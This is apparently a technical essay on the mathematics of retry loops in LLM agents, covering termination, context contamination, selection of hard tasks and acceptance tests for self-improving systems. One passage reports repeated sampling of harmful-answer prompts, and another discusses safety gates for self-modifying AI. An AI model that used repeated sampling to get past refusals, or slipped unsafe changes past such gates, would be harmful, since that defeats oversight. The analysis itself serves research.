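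Irrelevant text or a wrong number can therefore cause lasting errors on its own. Verma's added solutions may have been harmless because a new program depends on the problem statement, whereas the next count depends on the previous answer. If so, extra text should be more harmful in loops where the agent must track its own progress. Relevant text can cause errors too. A list of the codes already seen helped the model recognise repeats but also made it lose count in every run.

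### Newer models, and chances that do not fall

In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on buggy Python programs. Each model had up to five passes to repair a program, with a failing test in view. Most successful repairs came in the first two passes. More reasoning did not help, and it worsened the results for most models because they used up their token allowance before writing any code.

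Jaiswal and colleagues also had models follow wrong advice about a bug for up to five passes, then let them repair the damage without advice. Most of the programs never passed more tests than the original buggy version had. The damage is in the code, so deleting the conversation would not undo it. The result may partly reflect the choice of problems, though, since the experiment included only those that the model had already made worse.

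The success chance can also rise after a failure, even when the remaining tasks are harder. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents on 50 projects whose requirements are incomplete at first. Kimi-K2.6 passed 44.3% of the tasks in the first round and fixed 66.0% of the rest in the second. The two figures use different weightings, but the gap is large. Every model fixed a smaller share of its failures in the third round than in the second.

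Aphale and Singh's robot experiments include a case with no visible fall in the chance of success. In a separate study of 700 scenes, the model succeeded on the first attempt in 19.3% of them. Plain retries then solved 66.7% of the failures within five attempts. A constant 19.3% chance per attempt would give almost the same figure, 65.8%.

With instructions matched to the failure, the retries solved 87.1% of the failed scenes, as they would with a constant chance of about 34% each. This chance is higher than the 19.3% success rate at the first attempt because of the instructions. When the model had similar instructions from the start, it succeeded in 36.9% of scenes at the first attempt, and its retries did about as well. By contrast, the 21.4% recovery rate for editing failed programs corresponds to a chance of only about 5% per retry. These per-retry chances are averages over five retries,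 so the actual chance could have fallen towards the end.

These experiments provide little evidence about the strongest models. None tested the leading models of late 2026, and the clearest harm from old programs appeared in small models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on its second attempt than on its first, but it had only about ten problems left to solve.

### What a few attempts reveal about the rest

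An exponential curve has a simple implication for an uncapped loop. The chances E_0, E_0 e^(−λ), E_0 e^(−2λ) and so on add up to

E_0/(1 − e^(−λ))

which is finite for every positive λ, so some runs would never end if the curve held forever.

For mistral:instruct, E_0 = 0.299 and λ = 0.529, so the chances of success over all attempts add up to 0.73. According to the curve, the model solves 54.1% of the problems in six attempts, close to the measured 54.3%. The curve also implies that 44% of the problems would remain unsolved even if the model kept trying forever.

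But a chance of 0.299/n at attempt n fits almost as well. This sequence starts at the same value, but its sum diverges, so the model would eventually solve every problem with probability one. The table shows how many of the 164 problems we would expect the model to solve at each attempt.

| Attempt | Chance on the exponential curve | Problems solved | Chance 0.299/n | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
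| 1 | 0.299 | 49 | 0.299 | 49 |
| 2 | 0.176 | 20.2 | 0.149 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 9.8 | 0.100 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 0.061 | 5.2 | 0.075 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 2.9 | 0.060 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 0.021 | 1.6 | 0.050 | 3.8 |
| Total | | 88.8 | | 91.2 |

The measured total is 89. The two sequences differ by at most about three problems at any attempt, which is within the range expected from chance. Even if the measurements lay exactly on the exponential curve, the sequence 0.299/n would match them with an R² of 0.96, which Adnan and Kuhn would rate as excellent. We therefore can't tell from a high R² whether the sum converges.

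More attempts would separate these two sequences. After 20 attempts, the exponential curve predicts about 91 solved problems and the other sequence about 113. A longer experiment can rule out particular sequences, but it can't determine whether the sum converges, because that depends only on the chances after the last measured attempt.

A run of failures also does not show that the chance of success has reached zero. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) followed several repair tools for ten repairs and found that the first three or four brought most of the gains. Averaged over three models, one tool that writes software tests made no measurable progress at the fifth, sixth and seventh repairs, but improved by 0.4% at both the eighth and the ninth.

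The smallest chance of success an experiment can detect depends on how many problems are left. After six attempts, mistral:instruct had 75 unsolved problems. If it solved none of them on the seventh, its average chance of success on that attempt could still be as high as 3.9%, at 95% confidence. For phi4:14b, which had 11 problems left, the limit would be 24%. Ruling out a floor of 0.1% on the chance of success takes about 3,000 failed attempts in a row, yet a loop with that floor needs at most 1,000 attempts on average to succeed.

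A steady success rate over a few retries, like a falling one, doesn't show whether a loop ends with probability one. The robot programs succeeded about as often on retries as on the first attempt, but the measurements covered only five retries. If an agent keeps its history, the sixth failure might fill its context window or lead it to damage a file it needs, and its chance of success could then drop to zero and stay there.

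## Mathematical models of agent retry loops

Mathematical models of agent loops use assumptions about the later attempts in place of the missing measurements. In most published models, the chance of success either stays constant or drops once, after the first failure, so these models don't cover loops in which it falls with every failure.

### A constant chance at every stage

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) studies a system in which a language model writes a program and a verifier tries to prove it correct. The process has four stages: the model writes the code, the code has to compile, the system finds invariants (conditions that stay true on every pass through the program's loops), and a solver attempts the proof. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with the same probability δ. After a failure, the system repeats only that stage.

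A stage then takes 1/δ attempts on average, and all four take 4/δ, or about 13.3 for δ = 0.3. The loop ends with probability one for every positive δ, because the chance of success never falls below δ. Elsewhere the paper gives the average as 4/δ − 3, which can't be right, since with δ = 1 four stages would take only one attempt in total.

The paper also gives a bound for setting timeouts, but it is too low. A run takes more than k attempts if the first k contain at most three successes. For δ = 0.3 and k = 30, this has a probability of 0.93%. The paper bounds it by (1 − δ)^k times a constant, which is at most 13.3 here, giving at most 0.03%. The bound omits a factor that grows like k³, which arises because the three successes can come at any of the k attempts. In the paper's own simulations, the 99th percentile for δ = 0.3 is 30 attempts, which agrees with the higher figure.

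Those simulations consist of 90,000 trials, 10,000 for each of nine values of δ. In each trial, the program added four waiting times drawn from the model's assumed distribution. The average therefore had to be close to 4/δ, and for δ = 0.3 it was 13.316. The simulations used no language model, and Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real models to future work. The agreement shows only that the program adds correctly, not that a real agent has the same chance of success on its tenth attempt as on its first.

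To show that δ is realistic, the paper lists published success rates between 0.36 and 0.88, but most of these are for first attempts. It also argues that a language model with a limited context window is a Markov process, in which the next step depends only on the current state. That is reasonable if the state is the whole context. But the paper's model has only five states, each covering a huge number of contexts in which the chance of success may differ.

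The loop still ends with probability one if the chance of passing a stage varies but never falls below δ, whatever has happened before, and it then takes at most 4/δ attempts on average. Dantas and colleagues expect the chance to drift as the context fills up. They recommend tracking the recent success rate and clearing the context, or making the model's sampling more random, when the rate falls below 0.3. But a single run contains at most four successes, so a monitor would have to combine many runs to estimate the rate, and could easily miss a single run whose context had degraded.

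*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) assumes that the chance of success stays constant across attempts at the same step of a longer task, though it may differ between steps. The program always retries from the last accepted result, and a rejected attempt changes neither that result nor the next attempt's chance of success. A program can ensure this by deleting rejected attempts and sampling new ones at random.

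In this model, retries can raise a task's chance of success only up to a limit, because they don't correct wrong results that the check accepts. Suppose the check rejects an attempt with probability 0.7, 1% of accepted results are wrong, and each step allows ten attempts. A step then succeeds with probability (1 − 0.7^10) × 0.99, or about 0.96, and a 20-step task succeeds with probability 0.46. Unlimited retries would raise the task's probability of success to 0.99^20, or 0.82.

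Data are needed to tell whether such a model suits a particular agent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits Markov chains to records of real agent runs and uses statistical tests to check whether the records support the fitted chain.

### Constant chances that produce a falling curve

A loop's chance of success can fall with each attempt even if the model and the check stay the same. Wu and colleagues describe verify-repair loops with four constant probabilities: that the check accepts an invalid answer, that it rejects a valid one, that a revision repairs an invalid answer, and that a revision damages a valid one.

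Suppose the first draft is valid with probability 0.6. The check accepts 80% of valid answers and no invalid ones. Each revision repairs an invalid answer with probability 0.3 and damages a valid one with probability 0.5. If the loop stops when the check accepts an answer, the chances of success on the first four attempts are 0.48, 0.28, 0.26 and 0.25, and later chances stay close to 0.25. The first drop is large because a rejected answer is probably invalid, and a revision repairs an invalid answer with probability only 0.3. The chance never falls below 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, because even an invalid answer may be repaired and then accepted, so the loop ends with probability one.

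Wu and colleagues treat the four probabilities as stable only over a few rounds, with good reason. If the chances of repair and damage are constant and add up to less than 1, repeated revision moves the share of valid answers steadily towards a single value, 0.375 in this example. The share can't rise and then fall, as it does in the declines that Wu and colleagues aim to prevent. In such a decline, the chance of repair or damage must be changing, so a guarantee based on early values may not hold later.

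### One drop after the first failure

*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) assumes that a failed attempt stays in the context and makes later attempts less likely to succeed than the first. An attempt is a series of tool calls that must all succeed. Each call has one error rate on the first attempt and the same higher rate on every later attempt.

Let f be the chance of success on the first attempt, with a fresh context, and c the lower chance on each later attempt, with a contaminated one. (Yang calls them p_0 and p_1.) The first attempt fails with probability 1 − f and each later one with probability 1 − c, so

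S_n = (1 − f)(1 − c)^(n−1)

and the loop succeeds within n attempts with probability 1 − S_n. As long as c is positive, S_n tends to zero and the loop ends with probability one. The expected number of attempts is 1 + (1 − f)/c, because a run that fails its first attempt needs another 1/c on average.

Yang fits the model to results for the coding agent Verdent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The agent solved 76.1% of the problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Setting f = 0.761 and S_3 = 0.188 gives

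0.239 × (1 − c)² = 0.188

and therefore c = 0.113. With a constant chance of 0.761, the agent would have solved 98.6% of the problems within three attempts, 17.4 percentage points more than it did. The difference has a large effect on the length of the loop. At a constant chance of 0.761, four attempts are enough for 99% of runs to succeed, and the average is 1.3. In Yang's model, reaching 99% takes 28 attempts, and the average is 3.1.

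Yang reports that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001, but this is no evidence for the model, because Yang calculated its only free parameter, c, from the one result it was supposed to explain. Yang could have matched any result between 76.1% and 100% by choosing a different c. Other assumptions match the result just as well. If the chance of success is 0.150 on the second attempt and halves after each further failure, the agent also solves 81.2% within three attempts, but about 17% of runs never end.

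The data may not involve contaminated contexts. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* says that the agent had up to three consecutive attempts at each problem, but does not say that it could see the failed ones. The report compares this procedure to developers' repeated trials and rollbacks.

Yang's paper also reports results for two agents that started each attempt afresh. USEagent solved 33.2% of its problems on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas a constant chance of success per attempt would give 86.7%. OpenHands went from 26.8% to 44.1%, against a predicted 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps to differences in difficulty between problems, which the model leaves out. But the contamination formula would fit both results exactly, with c = 0.068 for USEagent and 0.065 for OpenHands, even though there was no contamination. Differences in difficulty could therefore also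 explain some or all of the gap for Verdent.

Two of the paper's other results contain errors. The paper defines a = −ln(1 − f) and b = −ln(1 − c) and states that b is larger than a, but b is smaller because c is smaller than f. As a result, its "universal lower bound" on the number of extra attempts is negative, although the paper says it is positive. With the Verdent figures, the bound is about −11.

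The other error is in a theorem about how to divide a fixed number of tool calls between longer attempts and more attempts. The proof uses a product of the calls' success probabilities instead of the failure probability from Yang's formula. With 100 calls and a constant error rate of 10% per call, the best split under the theorem is ten attempts of ten calls each, and all ten fail with probability 1.4%. By the same formula, 100 attempts of one call each would all fail with probability 10^(−100).

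Contamination does occur in some agents, whatever the cause of the Verdent result. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on tool calls and program repair. Among four candidate actions, the probability of choosing the one that failed rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 once the failure was in the context. If those were the only options and the failed action always failed again, the next attempt would succeed with probability at most 0.46.

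Gumaan also replaced the error message with a neutral one that did not indicate success or failure, and found that 83% of the effect came from the text of the failed call and very little from the message. A model that tends to copy recent text will also copy a failed call.

In Yang's model, clearing the context before every attempt restores the chance f. This works only if the new attempt can differ from the first. Gumaan points out that a model that always chooses the most likely token will repeat its action. If that action fails again, the success chance is zero from the second attempt on, so clearing the context turns a loop that would end with probability one into one that may run forever.

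### An agent whose chance keeps falling

Yang leaves a gradual decline in the chance of success to future work. We illustrate this case with an agent that starts with 4,000 tokens of context and succeeds on its first attempt with probability 0.6. Every failure adds 1,000 tokens, so the context for attempt n has 1,000(n + 3) tokens. We assume that the chance of success depends only on this length, and compare four versions of the agent.

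In the first version, the chance of success is inversely proportional to the length of the context, so it is 2.4/(n + 3) on attempt n. In the second, it halves with every 3,000 tokens added. It also halves at this rate in the third and fourth versions, but the program limits the length of the context. In the third, the program summarises old failures to keep the added text within 3,000 log₂ n tokens. The full text fits within this limit through attempt 11. From attempt 12 on, the program has to summarise, and the chance is 0.6 × 2^(−log₂ n), or 0.6/n. In the fourth, the program deletes the oldest failures to keep the whole context within 10,000 tokens. That leaves room for 6,000 added tokens, or two halvings, so the chance never falls below 0.15.

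| Version | Chance on attempt n | Still running after 10 attempts | After 100 | Runs that never end | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse to length | 2.4/(n + 3) | 1.6% | 0.01% | none | 2.14 |
| Halving | 0.6 × 2^(−(n−1)/3) | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% | infinite |
| Halving, with summaries | 0.6/n from attempt 12 | 3.5% | 0.9% | none | infinite |
| Halving, with a length limit | 0.15 from attempt 7 | 2.9% | about 10^(−8) | none | 2.28 |

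The four versions behave almost identically at first. The chances of success on the first three attempts are 0.60, 0.48 and 0.40 in the first version and 0.60, 0.48 and 0.38 in the others. With a cap of ten attempts, between 1.6% and 3.5% of runs would end in failure, depending on the version.

**Inverse to length.** The chances are close to c/n with c = 2.4, so the expected number of attempts is finite. To find it, let E_n be the average number of attempts still to come just before attempt n. The loop makes attempt n and continues only if it fails, so

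E_n = 1 + (n + 0.6)/(n + 3) × E_(n+1)

This holds for E_n = (n + 2)/1.4, which gives E_1 of about 2.14. A run that has failed ten times needs another 9.3 attempts on average.

If each failure adds d tokens, the chance of success on attempt n is 2,400/(4,000 + d(n − 1)), so c = 2,400/d. The loop ends with probability one for every d, but the expected number of attempts is infinite if d is 2,400 or more. An agent that pastes in long error logs could easily add that many tokens per failure.

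**Halving.** Each failure multiplies the chance of success by 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79, so the chances add up to 0.6/(1 − 0.79), or about 2.9. This sum is finite, so some runs never end. Multiplying the failure probabilities gives their share as 2.6%. These runs are hard to recognise early, since about 75% of runs that have failed ten times will never end, and 97% after 20 failures. The runs that do end take 1.9 attempts on average, fewer than in the first version, so averaging only the finished runs would make this agent look better.

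Even when the sum is finite, the chance that a run never ends can be too small to matter in practice. If the chance of success halved with every 30,000 added tokens instead of every 3,000, the sum would still be finite, but only about one run in 75 trillion would never end.

A retry loop whose chance of success on attempt n is 0.6/n from attempt 12 on ends with probability one, because the sum of these chances diverges. But the expected number of attempts is infinite, because 0.6 is below 1. The number of attempts has to roughly triple for the number of runs still going to halve.

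Even when the summaries grow logarithmically, whether every run ends depends on how fast they grow. If the program allowed 4,000 log₂ n tokens, the chance of success would eventually fall like n^(−4/3), and some runs would never end. With 1,500 log₂ n tokens, it would fall only like 1/√n, and the expected number of attempts would be finite. A program that summarises its failures therefore needs to set the length of its summaries according to how quickly long contexts worsen the model's performance, which its developers may not know.

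When halving is combined with a limit on context length, the chance of success never falls below 0.15, so the loop ends with probability one. It takes 2.28 attempts on average, close to the average for the first version. The guarantee assumes that deleting old failures does no harm. If the agent forgets which patches it has tried and writes them again, its chance of success could fall even though its context stays short.

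### Which decline is realistic?

Exponential decline with length does appear in published work. Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, define a model's accuracy on a prompt of n tokens as

A(n) = A_0 ρ^(n/K)

where K is the size of the context window, A_0 the model's best accuracy and ρ a number between 0 and 1. They use this formula to analyse how to split a long text into pieces. It is a definition, however, and not a result of measurements. The formula also implies a floor for any loop that keeps its prompts within the window, because accuracy is never below A_0 ρ.

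*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that accuracy usually falls more slowly than exponentially as outputs get longer. It cites measurements in which only 5 to 10% of tokens depended on distant parts of the text, and suggests that errors matter mainly at a few key decisions. If the number of key decisions grows more slowly than the text, accuracy often falls as a power of the length, and if it stops growing, accuracy levels off. The argument is about long outputs rather than retries, but these two cases resemble the first and last versions of our agent.

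A chance of success that falls as a power law of the context's length may still fall too fast for the loop to end with probability one. Each failure adds the same amount to the context, so the sum of the chances diverges only if doubling the context's length at most halves the chance. The first version of the agent is exactly at this limit. If its chance fell with the square of the length instead, 3.9% of runs would never end, more than with the exponential decline.

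The exponential decline in our example is much steeper than the decline that length alone seems to cause. In the comparison of 26 models answering questions about documents, 96,000 extra tokens lowered median accuracy by only about 10 percentage points. A chance of success that halved with every 3,000 tokens would have fallen almost to zero over that range. An agent's chance of success could fall as fast as in the example only if mistakes in the added text caused most of the decline.

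### Acceptance tests that grow stricter

Designers of some loops deliberately choose chances with a finite sum. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe a system that keeps proposing changes to itself and tests each new version against the current one before adopting it. This test replaces the proof in Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful.

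Every test has some chance of accepting a change that is no improvement. If this chance were always 5%, a system that kept testing useless changes would eventually adopt one. The designers therefore make the tests stricter over time. One of their schedules limits the chance of a false acceptance on test k to

α_k = 0.05/(k(k + 1))

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), these limits add up to 0.05. By Boole's inequality, the chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%, however long the system runs.

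Stricter tests also reject more real improvements. The table shows the chance of accepting a new version that wins 55% of its comparisons with the current one, if each test can use up to 512 comparisons.

| Test number | Allowed chance of a false acceptance | Improvement accepted by the system's test | By the best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 15.1% | 44.8% |
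| 10 | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Wu, Yin and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the system accepts only finitely many changes. The figures for tests 10 to 40 are not enough to show this. Over that range, the best test's chance falls by a factor of 3.6 while the test number rises by a factor of 4. This is slightly slower than 1/k, and if the chance kept falling at that rate, the sum would diverge.

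The proof requires a limit on how strong the evidence from one test can be. Suppose no set of results is more than C times as likely for the actual candidate as for a version exactly as good as the current one. The test accepts such an equal version with probability at most α_k, so it accepts the actual candidate with probability at most Cα_k. Summing over all tests gives an expected total of at most 0.05C acceptances, so the probability of infinitely many acceptances is zero by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma. The candidates may depend on earlier events, provided the same C works for every test and every history.

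If each test has 20 comparisons and a candidate has a 45% to 55% chance of winning each one, each result is at most 1.1 times as likely as it would be if the two versions were equal. C is then 1.1^20, or about 6.7, and the system accepts at most 0.34 changes on average, even if it runs forever. At least 66% of runs never accept anything, so if we treat the wait for the first acceptance as a retry loop, most runs of that loop never end. With 512 comparisons, C is above 10^21. The theorem still guarantees that acceptances eventually stop, but it is no longer useful for estimating when.

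The designers' simulations show the drawback over a shorter period. In one setting, each of 2,000 runs had 40 rounds, and the largest available improvement was a version that won 55% of its comparisons. With a 5% limit every time, 3.95% of runs had a false acceptance, and the system accepted an average of 1.30 real improvements per run. With the stricter tests, those figures fell to 0.15% and 0.32. Nearly all of the false acceptances avoided were changes that made no difference, so the stricter tests prevented very little harm while blocking most of the system's progress.

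The theorem does not apply if the amount of evidence grows, and the growth can be slow. By the paper's formula for a simple test, about 1,500 comparisons are enough for the first test to accept a candidate that wins 55% of them at least half the time. The tenth test needs about 2,600 and the thousandth about 4,900. If the number of comparisons meets this requirement at each test, every such candidate has at least an even chance of being accepted, and the system never stops improving as long as it keeps finding them.

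In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) studies the same conflict for a gate meant to accept safe changes and reject unsafe ones. The chances of accepting an unsafe change should have a finite sum, while the chances of accepting a safe one should have an infinite sum. Scrivens proves that both conditions cannot hold if the chance of accepting an unsafe change falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1 and the two kinds of change look sufficiently alike. The chance of accepting a safe change is then at most a constant times the chance of accepting an unsafe one raised to a power β below 1, and β can be close enough to 1 for the sum to remain finite. With p = 2 and β = 0.75, for example, the bound falls at least as fast as n^(−1.5), so its sum is finite.

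This argument does not rule out a slower schedule. The chances 1/(n ln² n), starting at n = 2, have a finite sum, but raising them to any power below 1 makes the sum infinite. A gate that used this schedule might therefore accept infinitely many safe changes while keeping the total risk finite, though it would accept them very rarely. In an example by Scrivens with a million proposed changes and a total risk budget of 1, even the best gate of this kind accepts at most about 87 safe changes on average.

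A gate that accepts a change only after proving it safe avoids this conflict, because it makes no false acceptances and so never needs to become stricter. Scrivens tested one on small updates to GPT-2, an early language model, and it accepted 35% of the safe changes. The proofs relied on estimates of how strongly an update can affect the model's behaviour, so they rule out unsafe changes only if those estimates are correct.

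## Falling success rates that come from the mix of tasks

An agent's measured success rate at each attempt is the share of the still-unsolved tasks that it solves. This rate can fall even if no task gets harder and the agent never sees its failures, because the agent tends to solve the easy tasks early and the tasks left for later attempts are harder on average. The sum of the rates still determines whether a loop that starts on a randomly chosen task ends with probability one, but the rates alone don't show why they fall.

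### Easy tasks leave first

Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a 0.9 chance of success on every attempt, and the other half are hard, with a 0.1 chance. The first attempt solves half of all tasks. Only one in ten of the remaining tasks is easy, so the second attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

| Attempt | Easy tasks among those left | Success rate | Unsolved afterwards | Attempts paid for per added success |
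|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.18 | 41% | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 0.11 | 36% | 9.1 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 33% | 9.9 |

The success rate levels off at 0.1, when almost all the remaining tasks are hard. The loop ends with probability one and takes 5.6 attempts on average. If every task had a 0.5 chance of success, the first attempt would succeed just as often, but the loop would take only 2 attempts on average.

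Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, uses this example to explain why retries become expensive. In Huang's model, each task has its own fixed success chance, attempts at the same task are independent, and every attempt costs the same. After a failure, the program restores the original prompt and files. Let μ_r be the average success chance of the tasks that reach attempt r, and Var_r the variance of those chances, which measures how widely they differ. Then

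μ_(r+1) = μ_r − Var_r/(1 − μ_r)

A task with chance p of success stays in the pool with probability 1 − p. The new average is therefore the average of p(1 − p) over the old pool, divided by the share of tasks that failed, 1 − μ_r. The average of p(1 − p) is μ_r − μ_r² − Var_r, so the new average is μ_r − Var_r/(1 − μ_r). In the example, the variance at the start is 0.4² = 0.16, so the new average is 0.5 − 0.16/0.5 = 0.18.

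By this formula, selection can never raise the success rate. The rate stays level only if all the remaining tasks have the same chance of success, and then it stays level on every later attempt. If the rate rises, or holds steady for several attempts and then drops, there must be a cause other than selection, unless the change is just random variation in the data.

### The retry tax and the choice of a cap

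In the example, a loop capped at one attempt makes 2 attempts per solved task. With a cap of two, it solves 59% of the tasks and averages 1.5 attempts per task, or 2.5 per solved task. Huang calls this increase the retry tax and proves that, under the model's assumptions, it occurs whenever tasks differ in their chances of success. If every task had a 0.5 chance, the loop would average 2 attempts per solved task at any cap.

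Huang then measured the increase in three existing sets of repeated runs. The first contains ten runs of each of 12 coding-agent configurations on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The second has four runs of each of four conversational agents on 164 airline and telecom tasks. The third has four runs of the coding agent OpenHands, using GPT-5, on the same 500 problems. Huang put each task's recorded runs in every possible order, stopped each sequence at the first success or at the cap, and averaged the results. Allowing up to four attempts instead of one raised the cost per completed task by 77% in the first set, 24% in the second and 90% in the third.

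| OpenHands cap | Tasks completed | Success rate of the last attempt | Average cost per completion | Cost per added completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | 0.60 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | 0.16 | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | 0.07 | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | 0.05 | $1.32 | $10.14 |

The success rate fell by more than 90% over four attempts, a steeper drop than in most of the debugging-decay measurements, even though no run had information from another. Hard tasks cost a little more per attempt, about $0.48 compared with $0.42 for a first attempt, but most of the rise in cost per success comes from the falling success rate.

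To choose a cap, Huang compares the value of a completed task with the cost of each completion that another attempt would add. If a completion is worth $5, the service should allow two attempts, since the second adds completions at $3.02 each and the third at $6.96. The average cost per completion is misleading because it is only $1.32 with a cap of four, even though the completions added by the fourth attempt cost twice what they are worth.

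In Huang's model, the expected number of attempts per added completion never falls from one retry to the next, so the operator can stop before the first attempt that isn't worth making. In the example with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, this number never exceeds 10. If a success is worth more than the cost of 10 attempts, the service should have no cap. When retries receive feedback, a later retry may need fewer attempts per added completion than an earlier one, so the operator has to calculate the total value minus the total cost for every possible cap.

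### Success chances that follow a Beta distribution

With only two kinds of task, the success rate soon levels off. It can keep falling if some tasks have chances arbitrarily close to zero. A convenient model is the Beta distribution, in which the density of tasks with success chance p is proportional to

p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1)

for two positive constants a and b. A small a puts many tasks near zero, and a small b puts many near one. The average chance is a/(a + b).

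A task with chance p survives an attempt with probability 1 − p, so each failure multiplies the density by 1 − p. This raises b by one and leaves a unchanged. By attempt r there have been r − 1 failures, and the success rate is

a/(a + b + r − 1)

These rates are close to a/r, so the earlier results for chances close to c/n apply with c = a. The loop ends with probability one, and the share of unsolved tasks falls like n^(−a). The expected number of attempts is finite only if a exceeds 1, in which case it equals (a + b − 1)/(a − 1).

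With a = b = 1, the tasks' success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the success rate at attempt n is 1/(n + 1). The escaping spline therefore has the same success chances as a loop that picks a task at random and then makes independent attempts at it. A task with success chance p needs 1/p attempts on average, which is finite, but the average of 1/p over all tasks is infinite because so many tasks have tiny chances.

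A real benchmark has a finite number of tasks. If none of them is impossible, the success rate eventually levels off at the hardest task's chance of success, so the expected number of attempts is finite. The Beta formula can then describe only the attempts before the rate levels off.

### A share of impossible tasks

Now suppose that a share h of the tasks is impossible for the agent, and that the success chances of the rest follow a Beta distribution. Each possible task eventually succeeds with probability one, so the survival probability S_n falls towards h instead of zero. If h is positive, the success rates have a finite sum and a share h of the runs never ends.

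The captured spline is an example. Its survival probability equals 1/2 + 1/(2(n + 1)), as it would if half of the tasks were impossible and the other half had success chances spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its success chance of 1/(n + 1)² falls so quickly because impossible tasks make up a growing share of those still unsolved.

The OpenHands results show how hard it is to estimate h. A model with no impossible tasks and a Beta distribution with a = 0.22 and b = 0.15 matches the first two completion rates and predicts 71.2% after four attempts, against a measured 70.0%. Under this model every task would eventually succeed, but solving 99% of them would take about 20 million attempts per task. If instead 26.5% of the tasks are impossible and the rest follow a Beta distribution with a = 1.08 and b = 0.25, the model matches the first three rates and predicts 69.7% after four attempts.

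In the data, 30 tasks succeeded in exactly one of their four runs. The model without impossible tasks predicts 40, and the model in which more than a quarter of tasks are impossible predicts 25. Chance alone could shift such a count by about six, so these data can't rule out either model.

### Power laws in repeated sampling

Larger experiments with independent attempts have found curves of the same kind. In 2024, Brown and colleagues drew many answers from language models to each of a set of problems. As the number of attempts k grew, the negative logarithm of the share of problems solved fell like a power of k. When few problems are left, this quantity is nearly equal to the share still unsolved, so that share also falls like k^(−b) for some constant b. (This b is unrelated to the second constant of the Beta distribution.)

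On any single problem with a fixed chance p of success, the probability of failing k times is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this exponential fall on each of 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts meant to make models give harmful answers. The average over problems still followed a power law because a few problems had extremely low chances of success.

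After k attempts, most of the unsolved problems have chances below about 1/k, because easier ones have probably succeeded. If the density of problems near p = 0 is C p^(b−1), the share with chances this small is roughly proportional to k^(−b). More exactly, the unsolved share approaches

∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−pk) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires a density of this form near zero. For a Beta distribution the exponent is a, so an exponent of 1 or less implies an infinite expected number of attempts. The rest of the distribution affects the constant C at most, and so matters little for the long run.

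One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. Every harmful prompt succeeded against it within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no group of very hard prompts to slow the rise in the average success rate.

An experiment with N samples per problem can't measure success rates much below 1/N. Schaeffer and colleagues handle this by fitting a distribution whose share below 1/N matches the share of problems with no success. On artificial data, this method predicted the exponent with about a tenth of the error of the usual method. But the fit assumes that the distribution keeps its shape down to zero. If some unsolved problems were impossible, the real curve would level off above zero while the fitted one kept falling.

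### One curve with two explanations

With a = 2.4 and b = 1.6, the success rate at attempt n is exactly 2.4/(n + 3). The growing-context agent whose chance is inversely proportional to the length of its context has the same success rate at every attempt. For that agent, every task is equally hard and each failure makes the next attempt less likely to succeed, whereas in the Beta model each task's chance never changes. Both models give the same survival probability after every attempt, so we couldn't distinguish them from records of when each run ended, even with a million tasks and a thousand attempts at each.

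An exponential fall doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose 28.9% of tasks are impossible, 28.9% have a chance of 1/2, 19.3% have 3/4, 11.0% have 7/8, and so on. The success rates are then exactly 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In general, if the success rate starts at E and each attempt multiplies it by q, with both between 0 and 1, we can reproduce it with tasks whose fixed chances are 1 − q^k for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The weight of each kind of task is proportional to

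E^k/((1 − q)(1 − q²)⋯(1 − q^k))

with weight 1 for the impossible tasks at k = 0. All these weights are positive, so every exponential curve of this kind, including the fitted debugging-decay curves, could come from a mix of tasks on which nothing decays.

The ambiguity also affects results from strong recent models. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) took 939 cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had submitted code that failed hidden tests. They told the model only that verification had failed and let it try again in the same conversation, up to eight times. Its success rates over the eight rounds were 0.30, 0.12, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02.

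A mix of easy and hard repairs could account for nearly the whole curve, although contamination is also an obvious possible cause because the model's old errors stayed in view. A Beta distribution with a = 0.19 and b = 0.44, chosen to match the first two rounds, predicts that 52% of the cases end in a repair within eight rounds, close to the measured 54%. A Beta distribution with a = 0.18 and b = 0.06 also matches the SWE-bench result that Yang attributes to contamination.

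### Running the same task both ways

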